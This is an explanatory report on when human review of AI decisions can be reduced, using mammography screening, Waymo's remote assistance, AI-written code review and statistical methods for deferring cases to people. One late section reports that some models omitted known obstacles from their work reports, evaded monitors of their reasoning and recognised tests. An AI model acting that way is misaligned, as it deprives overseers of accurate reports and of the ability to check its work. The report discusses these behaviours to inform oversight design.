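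| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The other figures come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in the Lancet. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller increase in detection, from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000, which could have been due to chance.

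Interval cancers are a better test of benefit than the detection rate, because a higher detection rate can include cancers that would never have caused harm. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93. A difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41), but the trial was designed to check that AI-supported reading was not much worse. The researchers had set a limit of 20% more interval cancers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, narrowly within the limit.

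A single radiologist may have done well because the software had selected easy scans or because it had marked the suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate these effects. It therefore doesn't show that a single reading would be safe without the marks.

Some of the saved time will also go to other work. Based on the trial's figures, a programme that screens 100,000 women would need 88,000 fewer readings but have 140 more cancers to treat. Radiologists would still save a lot of time overall. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says many Swedish regions have begun using the method.

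### Clearing scans with no human reader

To cut readings by more than half, a programme would have to let AI clear some women by itself. An older Swedish study gives some support for this. Karolinska Institutet (2023) reported that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and halved the reading time. AI alone produced 55% fewer false positives than two radiologists and found almost as many cancers (246 versus 250). But two radiologists also read every scan in that study, so AI never cleared a woman by itself.

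*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the same software on past mammograms, which gives a rough idea of how many cancers could be missed if software cleared scans on its own. The older version, used in the MASAI trial, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9% scored between 1 and 9, and would have been missed if the software had cleared every scan scoring below 10. The newer version reduced that share to 6.5%. At MASAI's detection rate, that means about eight missed cancers per 10,000 women with the older version and four with the newer one.

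A cautious programme would clear only the scans with the lowest scores, which would miss fewer cancers but also save fewer readings. It would also have to count the cancers that radiologists miss. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening. If radiologists used the time saved on easy scans to look harder at the top-scoring ones, screening might find more cancers overall. Only a trial that leaves low-scoring scans unread could settle this, and it would need at least two years to measure its most important result, the number of interval cancers.

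The law can prevent a screening programme from letting AI handle some scans alone, whatever the evidence. Britain's 2017 regulations on medical radiation require a recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure by a trained person whom the employer has authorised. They do not require a second reader, which is the screening programme's own standard, so a British programme could adopt the MASAI method and cut up to half its readings without any change to the regulations. The human decision requirement prevents only the removal of the remaining readings, which Rajpurkar and Topol's plan would need for the scans that AI handles alone.

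### Remote driving and remote advice

A person can help a driverless car remotely in two ways. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a video link. This saves no labour while the person is driving, because one person can drive only one car at a time. In remote advice, the software keeps driving and the person answers questions, such as whether the car may pass a blocked lane.

Most self-driving car companies say their remote staff only advise the cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven American companies, reports that Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff respond when a car sends a request rather than watching continuously, and that the software can reject their advice.

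In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging, so there were fewer than 43 on the road per staff member. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, about 2,400 an hour, so the staff could have spent an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each ride.

The true figure may be much lower, but outsiders can't calculate it because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in. This review rate would be the best measure of how much of the driving still depends on people.

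The saving in drivers' labour is still large. If a human taxi driver gave two rides an hour, 400,000 rides a week would take 200,000 hours of driving. Keeping seventy remote staff on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, about a seventeenth as much. This leaves out the people who clean the cars, recover broken ones and talk to passengers. Half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad, so the company has also moved some of the remaining labour to another country. That could help a place that is short of workers, although Markey's office considers overseas assistance a safety and security risk.

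Waymo's fleet has since grown to about 4,000 vehicles, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, it would then need about 470 remote staff on duty at any time. It could need fewer if better software sent fewer requests, or more if the cars moved into places where driving is harder.

### One supervisor for each vehicle

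Suppose each supervisor looks after N vehicles, each of which used to need its own driver. Then

share of driver labour saved = 1 − 1/N

Having one supervisor per vehicle saves no labour, however well the software drives. Assigning two vehicles to each supervisor saves half the labour, assigning three saves 67% and assigning 43 saves 98%. Going from one vehicle per supervisor to three therefore saves more than twice as much labour as going from three to 43.

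Japan has Level 4 services at both of the lower ratios. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within set conditions and nobody has to be ready to take over. Japanese law still requires the operator to appoint a supervisor, who can ride in the vehicle or work remotely. When Japan's first Level 4 road service opened in 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, one person in a control room supervised up to three slow electric carts. Several later bus services began with a staff member aboard every vehicle.

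If someone has to stay aboard, a bus company that can't fill a shift still has to find one person for every bus. Recruitment may be easier if the job no longer requires a bus driver's licence, and keeping someone aboard may be sensible at first, especially if a permit allows the company to remove that person later.

A remote supervisor can also introduce errors. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The software can reject bad advice, but this did not prevent the violation.

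### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The car then stays where it is until someone answers. During that wait it is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even though it drives the rest of the trip without anyone's approval.

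Waymo (2026) described the power cut in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The cut began affecting traffic signals around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

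Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, but in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes. The figure of 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some press and official accounts is a count of stops, not vehicles.

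Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

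The cars could mostly handle the intersections. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

An average ratio of staff to vehicles doesn't show how a team with ample capacity on most days can fall behind within an hour. In an invented example, 70 staff can each answer one request a minute, and a normal evening brings 35 requests a minute, so the staff are idle half the time. If a power cut adds another 40 requests a minute, requests exceed capacity by 5 a minute, and after 55 minutes 275 cars are waiting. A new request then takes about four minutes to reach a person.

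Sharing staff across a large fleet works well when requests are independent, because usually only a few cars need help at the same time. But a power cut makes many cars send the same request at once. Standing still is also a poor default in an intersection, where the car can block an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, argues that a car's classification should depend on what it does while it waits. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop would count as Level 4.

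Waymo introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars, and kept them as the fleet grew. It has since enabled the cars to recognise when they are in a blackout area, so they send fewer requests, which in effect lowers the review rate for dark signals. It has also set up an alert for surges in requests. Whether the lower review rate made the cars less safe depends on how often a remote worker would have told a car not to go, and Waymo has not published that figure. Waymo says in its filing that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the help was necessary.

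### Software: more output and thinner review

Software companies offer the clearest measurements of review under pressure, because their systems record who checked what. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before it is added to the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

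| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI use, based on comparing developers with themselves before they adopted the tools and with co-workers in the same month. The rest of the increase affected everyone at once and could have had other causes.

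People reviewed a smaller share of the company's pull requests but a larger number in total. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, so the number with a human review rose to about 2.4 times what it had been. At the old review rate, it would have risen to 3.1 times. The lower rate therefore spared reviewers about a quarter of the work that the old one would have required.

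Much of the remaining review became a formality. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers did some of the reviewing that people no longer did. Even so, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

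The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. He and colleagues describe the company as close to a best case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects.

Review of AI-written code varies widely outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that rate stayed steady over the period. The median gap in review rates between pull requests with and without traces of AI was about 8 percentage points, and it vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. But among contributors classed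 as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The fall in review may therefore be concentrated among a small number of very productive people, in which case a company's average would not show it.

### From written code to released software

A pull request is several steps from a product that someone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

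Large increases in coding led to much smaller increases in the software that reached users. MIT Sloan reports that developers who increased their coding by up to 180% started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The researchers also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI effort substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two only work in fixed proportions. A standard production formula with that value is

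output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If A rises without limit, output still rises by only 26%. Under this formula, most of the possible gain has already arrived, and more has to come from the human side.

The study doesn't measure how much of the lost gain is due to human review, so it doesn't show that approval is the bottleneck. People also have to decide what to build, test it with customers and fit it into existing systems. Total app use didn't rise, which suggests that many of the new apps met little demand, and faster approval wouldn't change that.

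Directing AI also takes time. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, engineers reported moving towards higher-level work managing AI systems, but the interviews did not measure how many hours that work takes. One engineer said that junior colleagues came with questions less often, which is the kind of lost practice that Catalini and colleagues worry about.

The capacity formula should also include the time officials spend setting up the software, responding to its queries and correcting its records. The limit of 15 times the old output for an office that reviews one rent claim in five was based only on reading time, which averaged two minutes per claim. If these tasks add three minutes per claim, the limit drops to six times.

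### What sets the size of the saving

Dropping a check can save no more labour than people spent on it:

labour saved = share of working time spent on checking × cut in checking

If officials spend 40% of their hours reading drafts and start reading only one in five, they save 32% of their hours. Telephone calls, appeals and missing documents take the same time as before. The 44% cut in MASAI likewise applies only to reading scans. Radiographers still take every image, and doctors still examine the women they recall.

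Saved time becomes spare time only if demand does not grow to fill it. A screening programme invites a fixed number of women, so fewer readings leave radiologists more time for other patients. At the software company, developers used the extra capacity to write more code, and reviewers ended up busier. A benefit office is more like the screening programme, because deciding claims faster does not by itself increase the number of people in need. If easier applications brought in people who had never claimed before, staff would spend some of the saved time on their claims, which might be a good use of it.

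The benefit office also has to plan for requests that arrive together. When a large employer closes, hundreds of claims with the same unusual final payslip may reach the office in one week, and the software may escalate all of them. If the office staffed for the average week, these claimants would wait the longest. A rent claim can usually wait a day and a scan can wait several, so those services can work through a surge over time, which isn't possible when a car is waiting in an intersection. They can also handle similar cases as a group. One official could decide how to treat the unusual payslip and apply the answer to every claim, provided someone then checked a few of the results.

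In some workplaces, fitting AI into existing systems is a much bigger obstacle than the approval step. He and colleagues found that when staff at one company used the same AI tools on different code projects, output rose by about 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason. Lång describes the Swedish screening method as easy to adopt because it mainly requires connecting one program to existing IT systems. A benefit office with decades-old records is probably more like the older code projects. Many Japanese workplaces have not adopted AI yet, so a signature rule can't be limiting their savings today.

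The need for physical work also limits how much labour is saved. Waymo's cars need people at the depot to vacuum them and plug them in, as Stumpf notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. In a care home, most of the job is physical. Suppose care workers spend a fifth of a shift on records, and a tenth of that time checking and signing what software has drafted. Ending the checks and signatures would save 2% of the shift, or about ten minutes in eight hours.

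## How to tell when an AI system's judgement is reliable enough

Dropping a check that takes an official ten minutes is worthwhile only if the harm it would have prevented matters less than the time saved. Whether a system is reliable enough therefore depends on how serious its errors are and how many of them a reviewer would have caught, so no single error rate can serve as the threshold. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for small one-off payments but not for evictions.

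### When a review is worth its cost

The condition given earlier for preventing irreversible harm extends to any error, but it also has to count the correct decisions that reviewers spoil. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer corrects the error, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the review, including delay. The reviewer spoils a correct decision with probability f, at a loss of M. Review is worth having if

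p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors and never spoils a correct decision, and each review costs $15. If a wrong decision costs the claimant $2,000, each review prevents an average loss of $12, so it isn't worth its cost. If a wrong decision leads to an eviction that does $200,000 of harm, each review prevents an average loss of $1,200 and is worth doing. Review breaks even when a wrong decision does $2,500 of harm. If the reviewer's catch rate were only 13.6%, like that of Anthropic's testers, the break-even point would be about $11,000.

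The harm from wrongly changing correct decisions can easily exceed the benefit of review. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of correct drafts and each change does $2,000 of harm, the average harm is $19.80 per claim. That exceeds the $12 gain on the small payments, so reviewing them would do more harm than good even if it were free.

The office pays for the review, but the claimant bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal. An office that counts only its own costs might set L at the cost of handling an appeal, or at zero if the claimant never appeals. Someone outside the office may therefore have to set L.

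The rule also uses only averages, so it treats 500 wrong decisions every year as equivalent to 10,000 in one year out of twenty, although the second would be a national scandal. And it gives no weight to a claimant's interest in being heard by an equal, or in having an official who answers for the decision. Someone could assign values to these interests and add them to the left-hand side, but those values would be moral judgements presented as measurements.

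### Letting the system sort its own cases

The 1% error rate is an average, and some claims are much harder than others. Suppose the AI is wrong on 0.1% of nine-tenths of the claims and on 9.1% of the remaining tenth. With $2,000 at stake, reviewing an easy claim prevents $1.20 of loss and reviewing a hard one prevents $109. A system that can distinguish the two would let the office review only the hard tenth. Researchers have developed several ways to identify the hard claims.

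| Method | What goes in | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The probability of each possible answer, and the cost of passing a case on | The lowest expected cost | The probabilities are correct |
| Selective prediction | A confidence score, past cases with known answers, and a target error rate | With a chosen probability, an error rate below the target among the cases the system decides | Past and new cases are independent draws from one population |
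| Learning to defer | Past cases with known answers and a person's own decisions on them | With unlimited data, the best division of cases between system and person | Future cases and reviewers resemble past ones |
| Conformal risk control | Past cases with known answers, a measure of loss, and a target | An average loss on the next case no higher than the target | The next case could have come from the same pool as the past ones, and more caution never increases the loss |

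The engineer C. K. Chow published the first of these rules in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and passing the case to a person carries a penalty of k. If the system gives its best answer a probability q, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − q, so the system should answer only if 1 − q is less than k. When k is 0.2, it decides alone only if q is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need an exact probability. Here, 88% and 96% lead to the same action. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general version of the rule in which k can vary from case to case, so an office could demand more certainty before an eviction than before a small payment.

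For the $2,000 claims, a $15 review gives k = 0.0075, so the software should decide alone only if its confidence is above 99.25%. If the reviewer corrects only 60% of errors, review prevents fewer losses and the threshold falls to 98.75%.

At thresholds this high, small mistakes in the probabilities matter a great deal. If the software reports a probability of 99.5% for claims it gets right 98% of the time, the office will skip review of a group of claims with a 2% error rate, well above the limit. Real systems usually have only estimates of the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Giorgio Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

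Selective prediction avoids this problem by testing the confidence score on past claims with known answers. The office ranks these claims by confidence and looks for the lowest threshold above which the error rate is reliably below the target. The score only has to rank claims well. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv (2017) set a 2% error target for an image classifier that could name five possible labels per picture. They could guarantee the target with 99.9% probability while the classifier answered for almost 60% of the pictures, which would leave the rest for a person to handle.

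Neither method accounts for what the person is good at. Suppose the software is right on 80% of claims with irregular earnings and an official on 70%, while on joint tenancies the software is right 95% of the time and the official 99%. A confidence threshold would send the official the irregular earnings and leave the joint tenancies to the software, so each would get the claims the other handles better. Learning to defer, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), compares the official with the software and gives each claim to whichever is more likely to be right. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proved in 2020 that a suitable training method finds the best division given enough data and a flexible enough model, but the proof does not limit the error rate of a system trained on a few thousand claims. The method also needs records of what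 officials decided for themselves, and these become less useful if officials tire or lose practice.

Conformal risk control gives a guarantee with a limited number of cases. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues explain in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the user chooses a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, such as the confidence below which it escalates a claim. With n past cases, a largest possible loss B and a target α, the office picks the least cautious setting for which

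(n × average loss on past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added B counts the next case as having the largest possible loss. Suppose the office counts a loss of 1 whenever the software decides a claim alone and gets it wrong. With 999 past claims and a 1% target, the office can choose the lowest threshold that would have allowed at most nine errors. If no threshold qualifies, the software escalates everything.

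Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps (bowel growths). They used 1,000 images to choose a setting that should miss at most 10% of a polyp's area on average, and 781 others to check it. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, the average miss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of just over one percentage point, so a single division could exceed the target. The guarantee is an average over both the past cases and the new one, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, so an office with an unlucky sample may do worse than 1%.

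The benefit office could also misread its 1% error target, which applies to all claims. If the software decides only a fifth of claims on its own and its errors affect 1% of all claims, it is wrong on 5% of those it decides. Selective prediction directly limits the error rate on the claims the software decides, which is usually the rate a claimant would want to know.

The assumption that caution never increases the loss holds if the office counts only the software's own errors. It can fail if the office also counts the harm from delays and from correct drafts that officials spoil, because escalating more claims can then increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in this case the loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum even when the office follows the procedure. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that guarantees are still possible if the office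 has enough past cases relative to the number of settings it tries.

### Language models' stated confidence

All these methods work better when the system's confidence rises and falls with its accuracy. The office can get a confidence score from a language model by asking it for a percentage, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But calibration alone isn't enough for sorting claims. A model that reports 95% confidence in every claim and is right about 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the office find the wrong ones.

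Early tests that asked models how confident they were in their answers had discouraging results. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that models were overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Figures that coarse are little use to an office whose threshold is 98.75%.

Models guess when unsure partly because of how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing earns the best score. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions.

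| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which applies Chow's rule to test scoring. At t = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

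Extra reasoning does not necessarily help a model recognise a question it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Training models to reason step by step made them on average 24% worse at declining such questions. A rent claim with a missing payslip likewise lacks necessary information.

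Better training can reduce overconfidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence with each answer and rewarded them both for correct answers and for accurate confidence, using the same squared-error score that Green and Chen used to pay their participants. Calibration improved substantially and accuracy did not fall. Models have advanced a great deal since these experiments, so an office can't assume that either the overconfidence or the remedy carries over to the model it buys. It has to compare the model's stated confidence with its results on the office's own claims. To show that claims rated above 99% have an error rate below 0.75%, the office would need about 400 of them in a row without a mistake.

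### How much evidence is enough

That figure comes from a simple calculation. If the true error rate is q and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

95% upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

An office that checks 300 insurance claims decided by an AI system and finds no errors can rule out an error rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 claims without an error. A single error in the sample raises the requirement to about 47,000.

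A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 claims without a mistake. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 would give it a 74% chance.

Conformal risk control can work towards the same target with about 10,000 error-free cases because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average loss over all the samples an office might have drawn, whereas the 3/n limit gives 95% confidence about one system's error rate.

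The decision rule gives the error rate below which review is no longer worthwhile. The table uses the same $15 review cost and 60% catch rate, on the assumption that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one.

| Loss from an uncorrected error | Error rate at which review stops paying | Clean cases needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 80 | 240 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 800 | 2,400 |
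| $200,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| $2 million | 1 in 80,000 | 240,000 |

A small office could collect 240 clean cases in a week but might never see 24,000 claims that could each end in an eviction. So the evidence needed to drop human review of the gravest decisions may not exist, even if the software is good enough.

Driverless cars face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the same pace, a fleet of 4,000, about the size of Waymo's today, would take less than four months. Large deployments produce evidence quickly, but they expose the public to the system before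 there is enough evidence to judge its safety.

A case counts as clean only if someone would have noticed an error. If the people checking the record catch 60% of errors, 30,000 apparently clean claims support an error rate of 1 in 6,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Suppose an office relies on its ordinary reviewers for both the safeguard and the record. It then needs

apparently clean cases = 3 × L / c

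At $200,000 and $15, the office needs 40,000 apparently clean claims, regardless of its reviewers' catch rate. A lower catch rate reduces the value of review and the strength of the evidence from a clean record by the same proportion. Specialists could instead check the system independently by deciding a sample of claims from scratch, which would take longer per claim but require fewer claims.

### Where a clean record misleads

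A system's track record is evidence about the kinds of claims it has already handled. If the law changes in April, 30,000 clean decisions from before April provide little evidence about how well the system will apply the new rules. Claimants change too, as when many people start working for delivery apps that don't issue ordinary payslips. Even the newest work on conformal risk control, such as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), assumes that the next case could just as easily have appeared anywhere in the sequence of past ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to populations that have shifted. One approach is to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones, but weighting can't make up for a lack of similar past cases.

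Confidence scores can also fail on unfamiliar claims. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for passing a case to a person. A case is ambiguous if the available facts do not settle it, as when a file omits that the claimant's husband has left. More training data may not help with such cases. A case is novel if it differs too much from the training data, and the system may then give a wrong answer with high confidence. An office would need a check for each. A separate filter can detect novelty by comparing a claim with the training data before the system answers, but detecting ambiguity usually requires looking at the answer itself.

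A low average error rate can conceal a high rate of severe errors. Suppose 1 claim in 1,000 could lead to an eviction. If a system makes no errors on 30,000 claims, only about 30 of them are of this kind, so its error rate on such claims could still be nearly 10%. Measuring losses in dollars instead of counting errors accounts for this risk. If the worst error costs $200,000 and the office wants an average loss of no more than $15 a claim, conformal risk control will escalate every claim until the office has more than 13,000 past cases.

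The 3/n limit also assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one system repeat the same mistakes. If the 30,000 claims fall into 300 groups of 100 that the software handles identically, the record counts as only 300 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Buying a second system to check the first may not restore independence. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two companies failed the same office task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI evaluation services, so it has an interest in such findings, but they agree with the warning from Catalini and colleagues about using AI to check AI.

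Small error rates add up over long chains of actions. If an agent completes each of 12 steps correctly 99% of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier one, it gets the whole claim right only 89% of the time. To get 99% of claims right, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 1,200 on each step. A record of single steps makes an agent look safer than it is, so the office should measure how often the agent gets whole claims right.

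*ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day's outcome were independent, the chance of avoiding failure would fall with each added day, and the best model would complete all five days of a working week about one week in six.

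### Test scores and real work

Most companies that sell AI to a benefit office will have test scores long before they have 30,000 decided claims, but a system can score well and still do poor work. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observes that the economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has since tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

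*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task in the November 2026 round. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so an office that used the index to choose between them would have missed this difference.

A piece of work can meet most of its requirements and still be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% in the October round, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding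 about those models. Software in a benefit office would make a similar mistake if it failed to open a payslip and recorded the claimant as having no earnings.

In November, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a system judge the quality of its own drafts. But the results differed by task. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

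Epoch's test, like a short clean record, is limited by its small sample. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A model that failed all 11 could still succeed on up to 24% of similar tasks.

Evidence of poor performance also goes out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's work on a real freelance project at least as highly as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% the following summer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. An office that rejected AI because of last year's scores may be wrong to reject it today. But an office that replaces its model can no longer rely on the old model's clean record.

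### When the agent leaves out what went wrong

An office that judges an agent by its reports needs those reports to be complete. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the newer models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate heading for this behaviour, "Blocker Deception".

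This kind of omission undermines the other methods. If an agent can't retrieve a tenancy record, decides the claim anyway and leaves the failure out of its summary, the draft looks like any other. The official has no reason to reopen the file, and the claim is recorded as having no problems. OpenAI says added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, so a system's actions can improve while its reports become less reliable.

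Reading the agent's written reasoning only partly solves this problem. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade software that monitors this reasoning, although mostly in tests that instructed them to try. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading it in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which weakens the assumption that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour at work.

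The office can check the result directly instead of relying on the agent's account. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests agents on long tasks in fields such as personnel and customer service, and grades them on what the databases contain at the end. The best model completed 51% of the tasks at the test's launch in July 2026. For a rent claim, a checker would confirm that the earnings figure matches the tax authority's, that the letter went to the right address and that the correct payment left the account. If she draws a sample of live claims after the agent has finished, the agent also has fewer clues that anyone will check its work.

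## Rules that specify which decisions AI may take alone

Some people favor a middle course between human approval of every decision and autonomy by default. Before the software goes into use, they would set the conditions under which it may decide alone and leave all other decisions to a person. Kandikatla and Radeljić defend a version of this view. They would first assess the risk of each use, then put a human in the loop where the risk is high or medium and on the loop where it is low. They warn that without such criteria, the degree of oversight may simply follow costs and political interests.

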